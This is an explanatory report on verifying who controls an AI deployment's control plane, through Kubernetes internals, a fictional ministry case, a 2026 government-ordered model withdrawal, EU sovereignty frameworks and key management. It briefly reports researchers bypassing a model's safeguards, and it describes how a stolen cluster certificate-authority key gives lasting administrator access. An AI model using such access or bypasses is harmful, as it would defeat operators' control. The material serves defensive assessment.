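# Verifying who controls an AI system's control plane

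## What a control plane is and what its holder can do

The control plane of an AI deployment is the set of systems that schedule, configure, update, authorise and stop it. The data plane is the set of systems that run a model on users' requests. Both terms come from network engineering. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that a router's data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes.

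Whoever gives orders through the control plane decides what a deployment's servers do next. Governments, companies and AI labs often claim that a deployment is independent of some outside party or firmly under their own control, and checking such a claim has to start with the control plane. In support, they tend to cite facts about the data plane, such as that the servers are in the country and the data stay on them.

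Suppose a ministry runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. The model runs in a national data centre on 64 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. A local firm, the operator, manages the deployment day to day and claims to control it. A foreign vendor supplies the orchestration software, the GPU drivers and support. An assessor, perhaps a regulator or an inspector from another state, has to find out whether the operator's claim is true.

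### One request, from login to answer

Early one morning, a civil servant asks the model to summarise a letter. No copy is running yet because the operator has set the cluster to shut the model down overnight.

The request travels over an encrypted connection to a gateway. Intel's *Inference Request Flow* describes a platform in which the gateway decrypts the request, checks a login token from a separate identity server, and passes the request to a second gateway, which selects the model named in the request. Inside the cluster, the request travels as unencrypted HTTP. Whoever administers the gateway can therefore read the civil servant's letter, no matter where the disks are.

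Next, the orchestration software has to start the model. The most common choice is Kubernetes, whose *Cluster Architecture* lists the parts of its control plane. An API server receives instructions, and a database called etcd stores the cluster's state. Controllers detect when a copy of the model should be running but isn't, and create one. A scheduler then finds a machine with room for it. On that machine, a small agent called the kubelet makes sure the program runs.

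In KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, a storage container downloads the model's weights or takes them from a local cache, and containers running the inference program vLLM answer requests, according to KServe's *Data Plane*. vLLM loads the weights into GPU memory through the vendor's driver. The model then writes its summary, which goes back through the gateways.

A colleague who asks something at noon skips most of this, because the model is already running. If the ministry's control plane went down at eleven, the noon request would probably still succeed, but the first request of the next morning would not. Engineers at Amazon's cloud division use the term static stability for systems that keep working normally while something they depend on is unavailable, and AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* recommends it as the best protection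 against the loss of a control plane.

The border between the planes is less clear than the definitions suggest. Red Hat's *Separation of control plane and data plane* places a "scheduler" on the data plane because it distributes requests among running copies. The Kubernetes scheduler, by contrast, is on the control plane because it decides where programs run. An assessor does better to ask what an administrator of each component could do with it than to rely on its name.

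### Five powers

A control plane can give an outsider five different powers over a deployment.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See prompts, answers, stored documents or weights | A support contractor has a key to the encrypted backups |
| Change | Replace or reconfigure the software, the model or its settings | The cluster automatically installs whatever the vendor publishes |
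| Stop | Halt the system by a command, or by letting a permission expire | A licence server abroad renews the orchestration software's permit every month |
| Observe | Learn about the system's state and use, such as load, versions and faults | The driver sends telemetry (automatic usage and fault data) to the vendor |
| Withhold repair | Refuse patches, spare parts or expertise | Only the vendor's engineers can fix the driver |

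A party can hold one of these powers without the others. The contractor with the backup key can read years of correspondence but cannot halt anything. The licence server can bring the cluster down without receiving a prompt. A vendor that sees only telemetry can tell how busy the ministry is but cannot control the system.

Someone who can change a program can also gain the power to read, observe and stop the system. They can replace the program with one that copies prompts abroad or shuts down on a chosen date, although the new program may leave traces that an assessor can find. The vendor can withhold repairs without any connection to the ministry. Cutting the cable blocks remote commands and telemetry, but it leaves the ministry just as dependent on the vendor for the next security patch.

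Storing data locally does not settle who controls the system. An article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a provider that keeps its EU and UK customers in separate regions, each with its own storage, under one shared control plane. The workloads are in the right regions, but whoever governs the control plane has administrative authority over all of them and so sets the effective boundary. CNCF also acknowledges that better architecture cannot remove every legal exposure. If a company headquartered in the United States runs the underlying cluster, it remains subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from such companies even when they store it abroad.

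### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many organisations that depended on someone else's control plane lost access to an AI model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the American AI company released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, nobody outside the company could use either version.

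Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.

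Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, or face financial and civil penalties. The restriction covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

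The order did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer and left its other models running. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic also asked AWS, Amazon's cloud division, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) includes a copy of the AWS notice timestamped 01:26 UTC (9:26 p.m. in Washington), about four hours after the letter.

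Some customers may not have known they were affected. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for calls to the two models, including calls from software that defaulted to the newest version.

When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5 that same week, it told customers that Bedrock, its service for renting models, keeps their data within AWS. The events of 12 June did not break that assurance, because the data could stay there even when the model became unavailable.

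On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that in exchange Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible for customers who used it through AWS, Google or Microsoft.

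Before the model returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests now went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Within three weeks, Anthropic had used its powers to stop and to change. It also held the powers to read and observe, since it monitored use of Fable 5 for attacks and required 30-day retention of customer data. The Commerce Department had none of these powers directly, and no source describes it as having a login, a key or a console. It did have legal authority over Anthropic, which ran one control plane and could ask AWS to act through another. An assessor who lists only the people able to log in will miss a party like the Commerce Department.

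European politicians had worried for some time about a "kill switch", and many concluded that they had now seen one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called the threat "no longer a hypothesis". Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used the switch for the first time.

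Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, makes the fullest case against this reading in *The Anthropic episode*. He notes that the government first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to everybody, including Americans. When that failed, it needed a legal instrument, and he reviews the options. The main emergency-powers statute requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is meant for directing production and is poorly suited to recalling a product. No agency has the power to recall AI software. That left export control, which distinguishes foreigners from Americans. On this account, the distinction by nationality came from the legal instrument and is not evidence of whom the government was targeting. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, agrees and adds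 that a White House determined to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it.

Christakis is persuasive about motive. But for an assessor, a kill switch is any mechanism by which a party can stop a system, whatever its motive, and Christakis grants that the episode proves such a withdrawal can happen. The government's order was a clumsy instrument, but it remains usable, and later events have made the episode harder to see as a one-off. Two weeks after the order, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies, again at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly settled a framework for frontier models without publishing it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in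 name only. Reiners, though sceptical, reports that the EU asked Washington for guarantees of future access and got none.

Less of this carries over to the ministry than that week's headlines implied. Anthropic's customers never had the weights, whereas the ministry has its own copy, which no letter to the model's developer can remove. But a similar letter to the vendor of the orchestration software and drivers could end updates and support overnight. Whether it could also stop the cluster depends on what the software needs from abroad to keep running.

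### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Much of the technical evidence about a control plane rests on a little cryptography.

A hash is a short number that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or several hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The ministry and the model's developer can therefore confirm that they have identical weights by comparing 64 characters over the phone, though a match doesn't show whether the weights are any good.

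An encryption key is a number used to scramble data or make it readable again. In the simplest arrangement, the same secret key is used for both, and anyone with a copy can read the data. Other keys come in pairs. The owner gives the public key to everybody and keeps the private key secret, and data encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the private key.

A digital signature also uses a private key and a public key. The signer computes the hash of a file and combines it with the private key, and anyone can then check the result with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. The check can't show whether that person was the vendor's release engineer, a thief, or an employee acting under a government order.

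A certificate is a short statement, signed by an issuer whom both sides trust, that a public key belongs to a named organisation or machine until a given date. Another issuer may vouch for the first, and so on up to a root key that the software trusts from the start. The machines in a cluster commonly use certificates to recognise each other, so an issuer can halt the ministry's system without sending a command, by declining to renew the certificates when they expire.

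Several of the five powers belong to whoever holds the right key. A decryption key lets its holder read encrypted data, and a signing key that the cluster accepts for updates lets its holder change the software.

### Ranking the evidence

An assessor might see five kinds of evidence for the claim that the vendor cannot change the ministry's software without the operator's consent. Some kinds are harder to fake or get wrong than others.

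The weakest evidence is a declaration, such as a letter in which the vendor denies having access to the control plane. A declaration takes almost no effort to write, and its author may sincerely believe it even if it is false. A document such as a contract, a network diagram or a printout of the update settings is somewhat better, because it commits someone to details that the assessor can check. However, it only describes the system as somebody intended it, or as it was on the day of the printout.

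A log is a record that the system makes as it runs. Whoever administers the logging may be able to edit it, and even an accurate log covers only what has happened. Two years of logs with no changes by the vendor would look the same whether the vendor had no access or had access but no reason to use it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that before 12 June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anyone judging the risk from the record before that date would therefore have put it at zero.

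In a test, the assessor has the vendor sign a harmless update and try to install it while the operator withholds consent, then checks whether the cluster blocks it. This is the first kind of evidence that bears on what the vendor could do, but it applies only to the route tried and the configuration that day.

Cryptographic proof is the strongest evidence. It includes valid signatures and attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what software it loaded. Nobody can forge either without the private key, however much of the network or the paperwork they control. But cryptographic proof covers only narrow claims. A signature on the orchestration software proves only that the vendor's key signed it, which gives the ministry little assurance if the vendor is the party it worries about. There is no cryptographic proof of who has the power to withhold repair, so the assessor has to rely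 on contracts and on a trial in which the operator's own engineers repair the system without help.

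## Turning a claim of independence into statements that can be tested

"This deployment is independent" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who the deployment is independent of or what that party cannot do. A foreign vendor might have no login to a ministry's system and still be the only firm that can fix its driver. A testable statement names a party, a power, a condition and a period, such as "the vendor cannot stop the model from answering requests in the 90 days after losing all contact with the deployment".

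An assessor can check this statement by cutting the connection to the vendor and waiting. Suppose the orchestration software needs a new permit from the vendor every 30 days. If the cluster halts because the permit runs out, the statement is false. A halt caused by a failed cooling pump does not disprove the statement, because the vendor had no part in it. The result also depends on when the connection is cut, since a cluster that could run for 30 days after renewing its permit will stop tomorrow if renewal is due then. The cluster must therefore be able to run for the stated period even if contact ends on the worst possible day.

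The condition matters most when relations break down. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026) argues that existing sovereignty frameworks mostly check compliance in normal times, and that few settle who may order a recovery or a switch to standby equipment once a provider becomes unavailable. Stark and Wilkie want control to hold in both normal and disrupted conditions, and they describe four ways of losing it. An organisation can lose the authority to set policy, the ability to run and repair the system, the evidence of what happened on it, or control of its keys and certificates. Loss of evidence should have its own statement, even though it is not one of the five powers that a control plane gives an outsider. If the vendor hosts the logs, a dispute could leave the ministry with no record of what the vendor did.

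The same form works for things the operator should be able to do, such as "the operator can restore service within five days of a driver fault when the vendor refuses to help". This is easier to establish than a statement with "cannot" in it, because one successful repair shows that the operator can do it, at least for that fault. Even after a hundred failed attempts to stop the cluster from outside, a different attempt might still work.

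### The ministry and everyone with a lever over it

The ministry, its operator and its vendor are fictional. Suppose the ministry's 64 GPUs sit in eight servers, and the operator's contract describes the deployment as independent of any foreign party. Before testing that claim, the assessor needs a list of everyone who has some means of controlling the system.

To help list the parts of the control plane, an assessor can use a definition from CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers that published a sovereignty framework in April 2026. CISPE's definition includes orchestration software, login systems, logging, usage metering, key and certificate management, the registries that software comes from, and the gateways that maintenance staff use. Its definition of critical assets adds backup systems, the keys that sign updates, and people. For each item, the assessor asks who could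 use it, replace it or refuse to supply it.

| Party | Possible lever | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Hires the operator and decides who may use the model | Stop |
| Operator | Administrator accounts, gateways, logs | All five |
| Operator's owners | Appoint its managers and can sell the firm | All five, through the operator |
| Data centre | Electricity, cooling, network, physical access | Stop |
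| Vendor | Updates, permits, driver telemetry, support engineers | Change, stop, observe, withhold repair |
| Support contractor | Key to the encrypted backups | Read |
| GPU manufacturer | Firmware (the software built into the chips' boards) and spare parts | Change, withhold repair |
| Model's developer | Newer versions and fixes | Withhold repair |
| Outside certificate issuer | Renewal of certificates | Stop |
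| Public software registries | Programs that the cluster downloads | Change |
| Foreign governments | Orders to any party under their law | Whatever that party has |

Each entry is a suspicion until a check confirms it or rules it out. Some parties are easy to forget because they never touch the software. CISPE (2026) specifically covers companies that could interrupt power or connectivity, and requires a provider that relies on such a company to mirror critical workloads elsewhere or spread them over several suppliers. The operator's owners also matter, because a sale could suddenly put the firm and every administrator account under foreign control. A statement about ownership therefore needs to specify the period it covers, as does a statement about permits.

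Eleven parties and five powers make 55 possible statements, even before the assessor varies the conditions and periods. Nobody will test them all. The ministry has to choose the ones whose failure it could not tolerate, for example:

- The vendor cannot install software on the cluster without the operator's approval, even for an emergency patch, at any time during the contract.
- The vendor cannot stop inference within 90 days of losing all contact.
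- Nobody outside the ministry and the operator can read a prompt, in normal use or during a support session, for as long as the ministry keeps the data.
- The operator can restore service within five days of a driver fault when the vendor refuses to help.

Even if all four statements hold, the deployment would still depend on foreign parties, because the ministry would have to buy its next GPUs from abroad, but the ministry would know which dependencies it had accepted.

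### The European Commission's eight objectives

Public buyers of cloud services face the same task on a larger scale. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions and needed a way to compare the bidders' independence. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives each a weight in an overall score.

| Objective | What the Commission looks at | Weight |
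|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Who governs and finances the provider, and protection against a takeover | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Which foreign laws and authorities can reach it | 10% |
| Data and AI | Control of encryption, location of data, origin of AI models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run and support the service alone | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware, firmware and software | 20% |
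| Technology | Open standards, open-source code, access to the design | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Control of monitoring, patching and audits | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy, carbon, reuse of hardware | 5% |

For each objective the Commission also assigns a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- **SEAL-0:** Parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
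- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outside parties still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but material dependencies remain and outside parties have indirect control.
- **SEAL-3:** Outside parties have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, with no critical dependency on anyone outside it.

Two honest assessors could disagree about where "indirect" control ends and "marginal" control begins. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the tender, ties the levels to more concrete requirements. At SEAL-2, a provider may need expertise from outside the EU, and it may lose updates after a break with its technology supplier as long as the service continues. At SEAL-3, the expertise has to be available in Europe and the provider must fully guarantee continuity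 of operations. These requirements come close to testable statements because they specify a power and a condition. However, they don't specify a period, so a service that survives for a week after the break and one that survives for two years would both count as continuing.

A provider's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any objective. A provider with SEAL-4 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on supply chain is SEAL-1 overall. The Commission set the minimum for this tender at SEAL-2.

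To arrive at the levels, the Commission put 43 questions to the bidders. Nine concern only the companies involved, contractors and subcontractors, and mostly cover ownership and jurisdiction. Another 19 come up again for every technical layer of the service. The guidance names six layers that should always count as critical: compute, storage, network, security, login and access management, and the most important ready-made platform services. For those six alone, the 19 questions produce 114 answers. (In a separate explainer, the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), the overall score rests on 48 criteria, and the Commission doesn't reconcile the two counts.)

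Repeating the questions for each layer is the most useful part of the method for an assessor, because a question about the whole service can miss a dependency in a single layer. A provider might own its data centres and write its own storage software but rent its login system from abroad. It could truthfully say that the service is mostly European, but it would have to name the foreign supplier if asked about login. At the ministry, an assessor would ask the same questions separately about the gateways, the orchestration software, the driver, the GPUs and the model.

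The levels depend on what the provider guarantees for critical services, and the buyer decides which services are critical. A level can therefore still hide a weakness in a service the buyer did not classify as critical. Anyone relying on a published level also needs the buyer's list of critical services.

### Why a score needs a minimum level

Each answer to a question earns points as well as a level. The Commission works out what share of the available points a bid has earned on each objective, multiplies it by the weight, and adds up the results:

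Score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Suppose a bid earns 90% of the points on every objective except supply chain, where it earns 40%. The other seven objectives have a combined weight of 80, so they contribute 0.9 × 80 = 72. Supply chain contributes 0.4 × 20 = 8, for a total of 80. A rival that earns 78% on every objective scores 78 and ranks lower.

For many purchases that would be the right result, since a buyer may accept a slower service if it is cheaper. Dependence is different because an outsider needs only one means of control. If the bid earned its 40% for supply chain because a single foreign firm can refuse the firmware that the servers need, excellent local staff and open standards won't keep the servers running. Yet the bid would stay ahead of its rival until its supply-chain result fell to 30%. A poor result is even easier to offset on objectives that carry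 less weight. A bid with nothing for legal exposure and 90% on every other objective scores 81.

The minimum level is meant to stop strengths on some objectives from offsetting a failure on another. The Commission compares scores only among bids that reach the required SEAL on every objective, so it rejects a bid that falls short on supply chain before adding up its points. Among the bids that pass, strengths can still offset weaknesses, so a SEAL-2 bid can outrank a SEAL-3 bid.

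### The 2026 award and the dispute over Google's technology

In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts, worth up to 180 million euros over six years. Three went to Scaleway, STACKIT and a group led by Post Telecom, all of which reached SEAL-3. The fourth went to a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, which reached SEAL-2. Part of that group's offer comes from S3NS, a joint venture in which the French defence company Thales holds the controlling stake and Google supplies the cloud technology.

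According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), the association CISPE warned before the award that legal jurisdiction made up only 10% of the score, so well-resourced non-EU companies could qualify despite failing on the most important criterion.

The Commission had explained in the framework that those objectives needed less weight in the score because the tender already contained separate legal and security safeguards. CISPE's arithmetic is right about how bids are ranked, as the bid with 81 points shows, but it doesn't account for how they qualify. A bid below the minimum level cannot qualify, however many points it scores. The Proximus group qualified because the Commission set that minimum at SEAL-2, which by definition allows material dependencies on outside parties. The dispute is about whether SEAL-2 is a high enough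 minimum. The Commission openly announced that non-European technology can meet it when European companies operate that technology within a strict framework.

S3NS bases its case on a French security qualification. In December 2025, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualified S3NS's cloud for three years under SecNumCloud, a demanding standard for cloud providers. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) attests that the service offers protection against non-European law. StorageNewsletter's *S3NS Received SecNumCloud Qualification for PREMI3NS Trusted Cloud* relays S3NS's announcement, which changed "protection" to "immunity". Proximus went further and described its combined offer as "a fully sovereign cloud environment".

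These claims are easier to judge as separate statements. The legal statement is that American authorities cannot compel S3NS to hand over customers' data, and ANSSI's decision is good evidence for it. The operational statement is that Google's staff cannot log in to S3NS's systems. The Commission's description of the Google-based environment as exclusively operated by EU companies partly supports this. The technological statement is that S3NS can run for a year without anything new from Google, and neither the qualification decision nor the award announcement settles it. The SEAL-2 rating doesn't settle it either, because the lowest-scoring objective sets the level and the announcement doesn't identify which objective that was.

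The Commission relied on the bidders' own answers, the documents they attached and whatever they had published. Its guidance lists this reliance on self-assessment and self-declaration as one of the method's limitations, because checking the answers took staff a great deal of effort. The Commission wants to standardise the questions and the evidence that bidders must provide, which would save work but still leave it with declarations and documents, the two weakest kinds of evidence. For a claim such as "the service survives a break with its supplier", a buyer could ask for the record of a test in which somebody cut the connection.

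The other limitation concerns the top level of the scale, SEAL-4. The Commission concluded that this level is not useful today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and it suggests relaxing the level at least temporarily. An assessor at the ministry would have the same problem, since no choice of operator or software gives the country its own supply of GPUs.

### CISPE's two badges

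Six days after the award, CISPE's *Verifiably Sovereign* (2026) called the official metrics opaque and presented an alternative that doesn't use scores. A service gets a badge only if it meets every requirement for it. Each badge applies to one named service, so a provider can't extend it to the rest of its catalogue.

The Sovereign badge is mainly about who owns and controls the provider. No outside entity may control the provider, veto its decisions or appoint most of its board. The Resilient badge is for services with foreign elements. The provider only has to be legally established in the area, so a foreign company's local subsidiary could meet that requirement, but the technical conditions are stricter. According to CISPE, the provider must keep a stock of key hardware, and only customers may control the means of decrypting their data. The Sovereign badge requires the provider to offer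 encryption or let customers bring their own, but does not require that only customers can decrypt their data. A ministry that is mainly worried about someone reading its data might therefore get more from the Resilient badge.

Several of CISPE's requirements are good models for an assessor's own statements. A provider must be able to maintain the entire service by itself or through at least two outside companies. For the Sovereign badge, a supplier's contract may let the supplier withdraw a critical asset only for non-payment, abuse or a material breach of the terms of use, which would rule out withdrawal at a foreign government's request.

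The Sovereign badge requires that critical components from foreign suppliers contain no "remote or build-in disable features" that bypass the provider's control. The same rule for the Resilient badge covers only remote disable features. A timer inside the software that halts it on a fixed date, without any outside signal, would break the Sovereign rule but arguably not the Resilient one.

CISPE is hardly a neutral judge, since fourteen European companies sit on the committee that wrote the framework and many of them compete with the American providers the framework would disadvantage. One of them, Clever Cloud, also belongs to the Post Telecom group that won a Commission contract. The evidence behind CISPE's badges was also no better than the Commission's at first. CISPE promoted the framework as a way to find rigorously audited services, but the 40 or so services it announced at launch had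 declared their own compliance, and independent certification was to follow within six months.

### Why legal exposure needs its own line

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that when senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit authorisation, he replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it."

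Carniaux added that Microsoft resists ill-founded requests and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer, and that its published reports showed no European company affected in recent years. PPC Land points out that such reports often leave out classified requests. His colleague Pierre Lagarde told the senators that since January 2025 Microsoft had guaranteed by contract that European clients' data would stay in the EU.

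Lagarde and Carniaux could both be right, because Lagarde described where the data go in ordinary operation, while Carniaux was answering a question about a valid order under the American CLOUD Act. Neither an inspection of every server in Microsoft's French data centres nor a perfect technical report on the ministry would reveal the exposure to such an order, because it comes from the company's legal position and leaves no trace in the equipment until an order arrives. Legal exposure therefore needs its own line in the assessment, with evidence from lawyers and company registers.

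CISPE requires that no subcontractor from a non-compliant jurisdiction can compromise the service "acting alone", but one government may be able to give orders to several parties. At the ministry, the support contractor can read the backups and the vendor may be able to stop the cluster. If both come from the same country, its government could order both to act, and so have both powers. The assessor should therefore record which governments can give orders to each party, then list the combined powers each government would have.

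Changing the owner of a service deals with only part of this. PPC Land describes Bleu, a French joint venture of Orange and Capgemini that offers Microsoft's technology. Microsoft holds no capital in Bleu, an arrangement meant to limit exposure to American law. Yet Microsoft acknowledged at the hearing that disrupted technological links with the United States would affect Bleu's operations. An order to stop supplying a service is separate from an order to hand over data. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost a model because of an export-control letter that demanded none of their data. The ministry's "legal exposure" should therefore be at least two lines, one for disclosure of data and one for withdrawal of service.

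EU lawmakers are now considering whether technology can make up for foreign ownership. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would tie public-sector use of cloud services to four assurance levels. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the lowest level requires infrastructure in the EU, the second demonstrated independence from third countries, the third EU ownership, control and personnel, and the highest full control of the supply chain. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American firms would find the top levels very hard to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

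Google Cloud objects that such criteria limit or exclude global providers regardless of the safeguards they offer, and points to its service for keeping encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. The objection has merit for disclosure, because a provider that can't decrypt a customer's files has nothing readable to hand over, no matter who owns the provider. But keeping the keys elsewhere doesn't prevent a provider from obeying an order to switch off the service, so it addresses only one of the two legal lines.

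For the ministry, the disclosure line might be "an order from the vendor's government cannot make the vendor reveal stored prompts, with or without the operator's knowledge, for as long as the ministry keeps them". A lawyer can establish whether such an order would bind the vendor, but whether the vendor would have anything to reveal depends on who holds the encryption keys.

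## Checking who holds the keys

For each key in the deployment, the assessor has to find out who can use it, copy it, replace it or withdraw it.

### The keys that matter

| Key | What its holder can do | At the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-data keys | Read prompts, documents and backups, or make them unreadable by destroying the only copy of the key | The operator has the disk keys, the contractor a backup key |
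| Model-weights key | Read and copy the weights, and decide whether the model can load | Unnecessary for public weights, useful if the ministry trains the model further on its own files |
| Administrators' keys | Give the cluster any order that the account's permissions allow | The operator's staff, perhaps the vendor's engineers |
| Key of the cluster's certificate authority | Create new administrators | A file on the control-plane servers |

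Keys that sign software updates belong on the list too.

The certificate authority is the least familiar of these and often the most powerful. It issues the certificates that identify everyone inside the cluster. When an administrator connects, Kubernetes checks that the authority signed their certificate, then reads the administrator's name and groups from it. Anyone with the authority's private key can create a certificate for an invented person in any group. Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 7* warns that an attacker who gets the key file has lasting administrator access, because they can keep making new credentials.

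The system:masters group deserves particular attention. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, its members bypass every permission check, and an administrator can't restrict them by removing their permissions. Trend Micro points out that some clusters create an emergency "break glass" certificate in this group by default, so one may exist even if nobody at the ministry asked for it.

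The assessor also cannot get a full list of administrators from the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide*, the cluster keeps no permanent record of the client certificates it has created and cannot revoke them individually. A stolen certificate works until it expires or the operator replaces the certificate authority's key, and replacing that key can disrupt the whole cluster.

Suppose the vendor's engineers installed the ministry's cluster. Kubernetes' *PKI certificates and requirements* gives the standard locations of three keys: the certificate authority's key (/etc/kubernetes/pki/ca.key), the key of a separate authority for the cluster's database, and the key that signs the tokens programs use to identify themselves. The assessor can check who can read these files today and whether backups include them. The assessor can't tell from file permissions whether an engineer copied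 the keys on installation day, so it is better to replace all three after the engineers have left, with the assessor watching.

On a rented cluster, the cloud provider usually holds these keys. Google Cloud's *Cluster trust* describes an internal Google service that manages the authority's root keys and doesn't let anyone export them. That protects the keys against theft, but Google's service can still use them to sign certificates. According to Google Cloud's *About control plane authority*, customers can instead set up their own authorities and signing keys, and then see a log entry whenever the cluster issues an identity. Those keys still sit in Google's key and certificate services, so the customer gains oversight and control of the settings, but Google still runs the services.

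### How envelope encryption works

Large systems usually encrypt their data with more than one key, using a method called envelope encryption. AWS explained the method in 2022, when it launched a service for keys held outside AWS. Envelope encryption depends on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.

1. The storage software obtains a new data key and encrypts a file with it.
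2. A key service encrypts the data key with a main key, which stays inside the HSM.
3. The software stores the encrypted data key next to the file and discards the readable copy.
4. To open the file later, the software sends the encrypted data key back to the key service. If the access rules allow the request, the HSM decrypts the data key and the service returns it.
5. The software decrypts the file, and often keeps the data key in memory for the next time.

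One main key can protect millions of files this way, and the files never have to pass through the HSM. Destroying the main key makes all of them unreadable, provided nobody has kept a data key. But a data key already in memory works without the main key, so withdrawing the main key may not stop anything immediately.

Kubernetes can protect the passwords and other secrets in its own database in the same way, and an assessor can check this directly. Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* suggests creating a test secret and reading its raw database entry, which should begin with "k8s:enc:kms:v2:". Secrets stored before the operator turned on encryption stay unencrypted until someone rewrites them, so the assessor should also look at some old entries. This check covers only the cluster's database, so the disks that hold prompts and weights need a separate one.

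### Four arrangements for the main key

| Arrangement | Who can use the main key | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held key | The provider's systems, within access rules that the customer sets and the provider enforces | The customer, through the provider's settings, and the provider |
| Customer-supplied key | The customer, and the provider's systems while the key is in their memory | The customer, by no longer sending it |
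| External key manager | The provider's systems, through requests that the customer's device can refuse | The customer, by disconnecting the device; the provider can also block decryption |
| Customer's own HSM on site | The people and programs that the HSM's administrators authorise | The HSM's administrators |

Providers also market a "bring your own key" option, in which the customer generates a key and imports it. This option belongs in the first row. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the customer still has to trust the provider with how it uses the key.

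With a customer-supplied key, the customer sends the key with each request. Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* says that its file storage service keeps the key in memory only until the request is complete. For virtual machines, however, Google keeps the disk keys in memory for as long as the machine runs. If the customer has turned on automatic restart, Google also stores a copy of the disk keys, encrypted with its own key, so that it can restart the machine after a crash. A customer who stops sending the key therefore withdraws it from future operations but not from a running machine.

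An external key manager keeps the main key on a device outside the cloud. AWS's *External key stores* describes a version in which AWS sends each request to a proxy, a relay program that the customer runs, and the customer's device does the encryption or decryption. The customer can inspect, log and refuse requests. Google Cloud offers a similar service and can attach a reason to every request, so that the customer's device accepts only certain reasons. However, Google supplies the reason, so although the customer can refuse a request, it relies on Google, the party being checked, to state the reason honestly.

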